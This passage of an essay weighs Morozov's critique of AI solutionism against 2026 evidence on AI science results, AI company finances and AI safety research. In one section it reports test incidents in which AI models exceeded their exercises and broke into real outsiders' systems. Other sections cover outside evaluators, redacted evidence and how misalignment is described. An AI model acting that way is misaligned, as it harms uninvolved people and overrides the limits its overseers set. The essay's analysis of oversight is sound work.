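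*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines how common this way of talking is in 14 texts from between 2017 and 2025, two each by seven AI executives and investors, including Altman, Marc Andreessen and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The doctrine is excessive trust in technology's superiority at solving complex social problems, and Pérez-Urbina counts Morozov's solutionism as one of its four components. He labelled individual sentences, for example as a vision of utopia or a proposal for a non-technical remedy. Each text's score is the weighted count of sentences favouring the doctrine, per thousand words, minus the weighted count of those against it.

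Ten of the 14 texts combine a near-utopian future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable driver of progress. In 13 of the 14, the author admits some risk and then argues in technology's favour, for example by offering a technical fix or a justification. The exception, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, admits no risks. Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text. They also differ a good deal, and Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy were strongly against the doctrine.

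However, the scoring is somewhat biased toward finding the doctrine. An author earns points for it by rebutting a concern with an argument, sound or not, or merely by acknowledging an outside critic. Pérez-Urbina warns that the scores are rough guides and don't measure what anyone believes. The counts support AI Now's description of the rhetoric, but they don't show whether the promises are false. An executive who wrote accurately about a technology that was going to transform medicine would also score badly.

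### Two replies

Walter Donway, writing for Econlib, a free-market economics site, thinks that Morozov's real target is capitalism and that AI is incidental. He objects that Morozov judges markets by a few disappointing start-ups from the past decade or two. Private enterprise also produced the modern food supply, mass housing, air travel and medicines that have lengthened lives, and Donway does not see how anyone could call those mere adaptation. He adds that an AI company cannot force its product on a public institution and can only offer it for sale.

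Donway is right that a list of failures that includes Theranos can't show that markets generally fail. His point about force is less convincing, because a city that has closed its bus routes is less free to refuse a price rise than it was before. He also remarks that Silicon Valley has a reputation for cosy relations with politicians, which is a reason to doubt that public bodies always buy freely and on the merits.

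Amodei poses a harder problem for Morozov, because he sets out the limits of intelligence himself. In Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he imagines AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, but asks how much each task would gain from extra intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes has little use for more pilots. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator built on the essay, summarises his five limiting factors:

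- Experiments take real time.
- Some problems need data that nobody can produce quickly.
- Some systems are intrinsically complex.
- People may resist a change, or have to stay involved in it.
- Physical laws set hard limits.

Amodei also says that an AI which obeys the law could not simply override the legal requirements on clinical trials, people's habits or the behaviour of governments. Pérez-Urbina calls the essay an example of "Benign Techno-Optimism" because it disputes that technology inevitably drives progress and proposes remedies that are not mainly technical. The economics blog post *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) agrees with much of the essay but predicts slower progress, because it expects institutions and laws to hold things back more than Amodei does.

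That disagreement is about speed, while Morozov's would be about whether people already agree on the goal. Amodei lists people and their institutions, alongside the laws of physics, as limits on how fast AI can achieve it. This is reasonable when nearly everyone wants the same thing, as with a cure for cancer. It is less reasonable for schools or welfare, where people may find out what they want through slow public argument.

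### Missing knowledge or missing agreement

The promises are most plausible where a problem persists because nobody knows the answer, and least plausible where people know roughly what to do but can't agree on who should do it or pay for it. Events in 2026 provide evidence on both kinds of problem.

Mathematics is almost purely a matter of knowledge. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). In theoretical physics, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations, each typically about a day's work or less for a world expert. It got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. If "everything else" means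 the big questions in science, Hassabis's plan is going well. These problems had answers that experts could recognise, and solving them required no political decision. The dispute among mathematicians over Navier–Stokes was about who deserved the credit.

The record in medicine is more mixed. In about 50 years of laboratory work, biologists had determined the structures of about 150,000 proteins. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted about 200 million, and the company released them for free. Predicting protein structures is a well-defined problem with a computable solution, but AlphaFold is a specialised system, not AGI. Hassabis said at Stanford that he would have liked to build AGI more slowly, at something like the physics laboratory CERN, and to release more such specialised tools along the way. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, but he said competition between companies and countries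 ruled this out. So one of AGI's leading builders had an alternative in mind, which supports Morozov and later critics, such as O'Sullivan (2025) in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, who reject the claim that such machines are inevitable.

Developing a drug takes much longer than working out a protein structure. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to discover drugs, gave rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial. According to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. Politics explains only part of that wait. Nobody yet knows how well the drug works in a large group of patients, and researchers have to treat them and watch the results to find out, as Amodei's point about experiments would predict.

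Politics matters more in deciding which diseases anyone studies. Hassabis says drug companies neglect diseases of poor countries because they can't make money there. He hopes AI will cut the cost of finding a drug from billions of dollars to tens of millions or less, so that a company could look for such cures without needing a return. Morozov would probably call this adaptation, since it leaves the market as it is and relies on a company's generosity, though people with the disease might not mind. But this is still only a hope, and Hassabis himself said the field should stop talking about curing cancer and "actually cure cancer".

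The promise is hardest to defend on climate change, because AI is already adding to electricity demand. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge* (April 2026). The International Energy Agency expects them to use 1,000 by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That would still be a small share of the world's electricity, and AI could prevent many times the emissions it causes if it led to much better batteries or cheaper clean power.

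The best case for Schmidt's bet is that governments would need to agree on much less if clean energy were far cheaper than coal. Yet he says the climate goals were missed because "we are not organized" to meet them, which is a political problem, and he proposes a technology to solve it. Cheap power would not settle who pays to rebuild flooded homes or who takes in the people who have to leave them, and AI Now counts both questions as part of the problem.

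Betting on AI and constraining it are not the only choices. Marcus suggests moving money from chatbots to specialised AI for the climate, and quotes the machine-learning pioneer Thomas Dietterich, who says large language models are not the AI that climate change calls for. Marcus's complaint that AI's scientific benefits were all still promises is out of date, given the results in mathematics and physics. His other objection still applies. He thinks society should have a vote on a bet this large, rather than leaving it to a few billionaires.

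### Morozov's own predictions in 2026

Morozov expected subsidised services and then steep price rises. OpenAI's finances fit the first part of that prediction. In the third quarter of 2026 it reportedly took in $10 billion and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent roughly two dollars for every dollar it earned (The Next Web, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, November 2026). Anthropic's finances fit less well. It had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion, or about three cents on the dollar, after an operating profit the quarter before (Fortune, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, November 2026). Anthropic is close enough to breaking even that it does not obviously need to raise its prices steeply, although it also has about $895 billion in future spending commitments.

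Companies also spend heavily on developing the next model, so these losses do not show that customers pay less than it costs to serve them. Another difference from Uber is that customers may have several suppliers to choose from. Hassabis says people everywhere can get nearly the abilities of the leading laboratories' systems after a delay of only a few months. A hospital with that choice is harder to overcharge, although switching would still mean rebuilding whatever it had designed around the old supplier's system. Testing the prediction would require tracking what public bodies pay for the same service from year to year, and whether they keep the staff who could do without it.

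His claim about the limits of the technology has held up less well. Morozov wrote that systems like ChatGPT do not, "by design", grasp reality beneath the surface of the data. He argued that earlier AI needed a Newton to explain why apples fall, while the new kind just predicts the next fall from millions of earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with the results of 2026. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, whom Scott Aaronson cites in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In the physics test, graders first marked several of the model's correct answers wrong because the human solutions contained errors.

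Morozov might answer that he was mainly concerned with institutions, whose purposes seldom appear in their annual reports. But models are also trained on doctors' memoirs, patients' complaints and many essays like his, and a chatbot can explain the Hippocratic oath.

In Morozov's hospital example, an AI may understand the oath and still follow a different instruction. If the managers ask it to raise revenue, a more intelligent system will find more elective surgery to sell. This part of his argument holds whatever AI can do, because someone will still own the system, set its price and choose its goals. Altman and Pachocki agree that people and institutions, not only the companies that build AI, should shape the future, but their plan gives a hospital's nurses no way to overrule its managers or its supplier. Morozov's complaint about inevitability also holds even if AI is powerful, since a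 powerful technology can still be one of several that a society might have chosen to build.

Morozov's case for spending the money on libraries and schools instead depends partly on what AI can do. Voters may value a library for reasons unrelated to test scores, and no AI result bears on those reasons. But he also says that such spending would do more for human intelligence than AGI would, an empirical claim that gets harder to defend as AI becomes able to teach more.

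## The charge against AI safety research

In his 2023 essay on AGI-ism, Morozov also criticised the people who want to make AGI safe. A month earlier, more than 350 technology executives and researchers had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Morozov thought they had misdescribed the danger. "The real risks of A.G.I. are political," he wrote, and taming rebellious robots would not fix them. He argued that even the safest AGI would not deliver what its promoters promise. He disliked a proposal for a "Manhattan Project for A.I. Safety" because he thought it assumed that there was no alternative to AGI.

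Critics who call AI safety solutionist often merge two claims. One is that alignment is not a real technical problem, because machines that escape human control are science fiction. The other is that the danger from AI is not only a technical problem, because people also have to decide whether to build such machines, who may own them and what they are for. Someone can believe that the danger is largely political and still think the machines might escape human control. Morozov allowed for this when he wrote that AGI "may or may not prove an existential threat".

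His inference about the Manhattan Project is weak. A city that pays for a fire brigade does not assume that its houses have to burn. Similarly, someone who hopes nobody will build AGI may still want researchers to study its faults in case a company builds it anyway. Morozov's essay mentions an open letter from that spring calling for a six-month halt to developing advanced AI, so some of the worried people had an alternative in mind.

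### Inevitability, power and closed meetings

Yulu Pi of the University of Warwick makes the charge at greater length in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety* (2025). Pi objects that the field works on the risks of AGI as if its arrival were settled, and so never asks whether AGI is desirable or whether the public could stop it. Societies have placed limits on nuclear weapons and human embryo research, and those limits covered research and development as well as use.

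Pi also thinks that the field neglects institutional power. The companies building AGI fund much of the research on its safety and hire many of the independent researchers, which affects the questions that researchers feel able to ask. Pi's example is Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety leader who helped draft a California safety bill while running a for-profit company that evaluates AI. That was a conflict of interest, but the example fits poorly in a critique of technical fixes, because Hendrycks was asking for a law. The governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

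Pi's remaining concern is that small circles of experts make the decisions. Britain's AI Safety Summit took place largely behind closed doors, and a later meeting in San Francisco was by invitation only. France's AI Action Summit gathered more than 10,000 contributions from citizens and 200 from experts, though mostly from Europe and America. Pi does not report that these contributions changed any decision, and if they changed none, the consultation was not much better than a closed meeting.

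AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, published the position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* in September 2025. In it, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp report that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. They take long-term risks seriously but reject AGI as the sole focus. They object to calculations that multiply a small chance of extinction by an almost endless number of future people, because the result outweighs any present harm. This is a fair objection, but it doesn't apply to people who think a catastrophe is fairly likely within their own lifetime, since their concern doesn't depend on counting future generations.

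The funding figure shows that alignment has a wealthy backer, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or labour rights. The amount is also tiny compared with Anthropic's spending commitments alone.

Loi and colleagues have better evidence in a quotation from the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse. The two call it a "tempting plan" to align a superintelligent AI, one that exceeds people across most domains, and "then rely on it to solve our other problems". They say this makes sense in many cases. The plan is strongly solutionist, because people have to solve only alignment and can leave the other problems to the AI. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also say that some challenges will arise before superintelligence can help, and that work on some solutions has to start well in advance.

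The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx goes further than any of these writers and denies that the technical problem is real. In *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, Marx (2026) says scenarios in which AI turns on its makers "will never come into being" and distract politicians from what chatbots already do. Marx's example is the February 2026 mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose victims included five students and a teacher. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account over violent scenarios but decided not to report it to the authorities. The attacker opened another account, and according to the Mother Jones investigation Marx cites, the chatbot helped plan the attack over the next eight months.

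Marx is right that this harm should not have to compete for attention with hypothetical ones. But it is a strange example to use against alignment research, because a chatbot that helps someone plan a murder is not doing what its developers intend. People, however, decided not to call the police, and a law could have required them to call.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

The clearest case of solutionism in AI safety is probably OpenAI's plan of July 2023, which set a deadline for solving a defined problem and relied on AI to find the solution. The company set up a "superalignment" team to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. The team meant to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use large amounts of computing power to scale up its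 work. OpenAI said that managing the risks would also require new institutions of governance, but the deadline and the computing power were for the technical work.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The four years end in July 2027, and nobody has yet shown that the problem is solved.

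Ten months was too short to test the research plan, so its end is not evidence that alignment was the wrong problem. It better supports Pi's point about power, since the team depended on a company that had other uses for its computers. DeepMind has a similar history, which Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby described in an interview with Pethokoukis (2026), in *FP! Week In Review #41*. Hassabis agreed to sell DeepMind to Google only if the deal included an oversight board for safety and ethics. When Google's parent company pulled back from the agreement, he fought a secret three-year legal battle to enforce it, but he still ended up in the race between laboratories.

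### What the tests found

Several tests in 2026 provide evidence on whether the technical fault is real. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

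Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into outsiders' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

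These incidents are far from human extinction, and the testers had created the conditions for them. But the models did things nobody had asked for, to people who had no part in the tests, and that is a technical fault even if an AI company describes it.

The description still matters because it affects the remedy. A faulty setup calls for a better test, whereas a reckless model may need new training or should perhaps stay unreleased. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a list of complaints against the company by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety laws. One concerns a letter to Congress that attributed such incidents to the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", a claim Anthropic later walked back. Morozov's advice to look at who defines the problem is useful because the company had an obvious interest in the milder description.

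METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has examined how dangerous Anthropic's models are. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But they thought it was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

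If they are right, the risk will grow as the models improve, unless alignment researchers learn to make them reliable or someone limits their capabilities. The first solution is technical and the second is political, so the finding does not favour either side of the argument about solutionism.

### Calls for pauses, treaties and limits

Many of the people who fear AI ask for political measures as well. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. AI 2040, a scenario published in 2026 as a continuation of AI 2027, sets out a preferred "Plan A" in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Pethokoukis finds the scenario absurd because it has the economy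 growing by 50 per cent in 2032 and by an average of 100 per cent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 per cent. He may be right about the economics, but the growth figures have little bearing on whether the two governments could agree to a delay and check each other's compliance.

Even Amodei (2026), who heads a leading laboratory, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and argued that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and "the societies that govern it". Loi and colleagues give more evidence of political activity, although they mean it as criticism. A fellowship that Open Philanthropy paid for placed a staff member with Senator Martin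 Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy.

So the charge that the field offers only technical remedies is wrong. Pi's complaint about inevitability is more justified, because a deal to delay superintelligence until 2040 and a plan to pace its development both still treat it as the eventual outcome. Only the 2025 statement makes building superintelligence depend on whether the public wants it.

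### The reformers and their counter-charge

Some writers on the left reject the choice between the critics and the people who fear AI. One is the journalist Garrison Lovely, whose book *Obsolete* Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) reviews with approval. Lovely divides the debate into worriers, accelerationists and critics, and calls himself a reformer. He thinks that AI's present harms and its possible catastrophes are both caused by "competitive pressure, concentrated power, and a staggering lack of accountability". In his view, the same laws could therefore address both chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves and an AGI that threatens national security. The argument is attractive, but it works better for some harms than for others. A law that makes companies liable for what their chatbots say would help the teenagers at once, but nobody could use it to sue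 after a catastrophe that destroyed the courts.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman is harsher about his own side. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, he compares the left's attitude to AI with the right's denial of climate change. Sceptics first said that chatbots only imitate, then that they cannot reason, then that no serious business uses them, and then that AI is a bubble. *The left is missing out on AI*, from the AI publication Transformer, collects examples, such as the novelist Cory Doctorow's description of AI as "just a word guessing program". It grants that the industry earned some of this distrust by promoting cryptocurrencies and by building machines that its own executives say might destroy the world. It also names exceptions, above all Senator Bernie Sanders.

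The counter-charge applies to Marx and to Morozov's remark that systems like ChatGPT do not grasp reality, but not to AlgorithmWatch or Pi. Pi asks whether anyone should build AGI, and that question becomes more urgent if someone can.

Bregman wants government institutes that test AI, international treaties like those on nuclear weapons, more computing power for democratic countries and a share of the wealth for every citizen. He rejects a moratorium because data centres that California refuses would be built in Texas or Abu Dhabi. This is the kind of inevitability argument that Pi complains about. It is also hard to reconcile with his observation that democratic countries control chokepoints in the supply of chips, such as the Dutch firm ASML, whose machines every leading chip factory needs. If control of those chokepoints is enough to back a treaty, it might also be enough to enforce a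 halt.

### Does safety work delay political control?

Critics and reformers disagree about whether technical safety work delays political control of AI or supplies what that control needs. Pi and Bregman both cite nuclear weapons, and the history of test bans suggests that control needs measurement. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because the Americans and the Soviets could not agree on how to verify a ban on underground tests.

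Measurements have already influenced the argument about AI. Bregman's main evidence is a METR chart of the longest programming task that an AI can complete alone, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He says that time rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. He also relies on the British institute's finding that two new models could break into critical computer systems. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which would mean little if nobody knew how to test a model. Amodei says Anthropic played "a key role" in the law and argued for a stronger version.

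The argument that safety work causes delay is strongest where companies control the measuring. Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators such as METR inside every leading laboratory, much as supervisors work alongside staff at some banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them. He expects evaluators without legal backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron, or to take better-paid jobs at the company they are checking. Gyges (2026) points in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

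The Japanese journalist Akinai (2026) reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Staff Employee-Level Access* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team, with no company veto over their risk analysis. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A captured evaluator would probably not have published that finding. But in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors, which may well be true,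 but legislators can't check it.

Calvin's list includes a leaked bill that Anthropic drafted for Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. Mowshowitz thought passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. The draft is evidence that an AI company tried to replace state controls with rules it wrote itself, but not that alignment research led any legislature to postpone a law. Karpf, Pi and Marx give no example of such a delay either, so the claim that technical work displaces politics is still mostly an assertion.

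Someone must also have the power to act on a measurement. Calvin's list also includes Anthropic's revised safety policy, which dropped the company's promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. So if a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic largely decides what happens next. A legislature could change that without waiting for new alignment results, though it would need tests like METR's to determine where the threshold lies.
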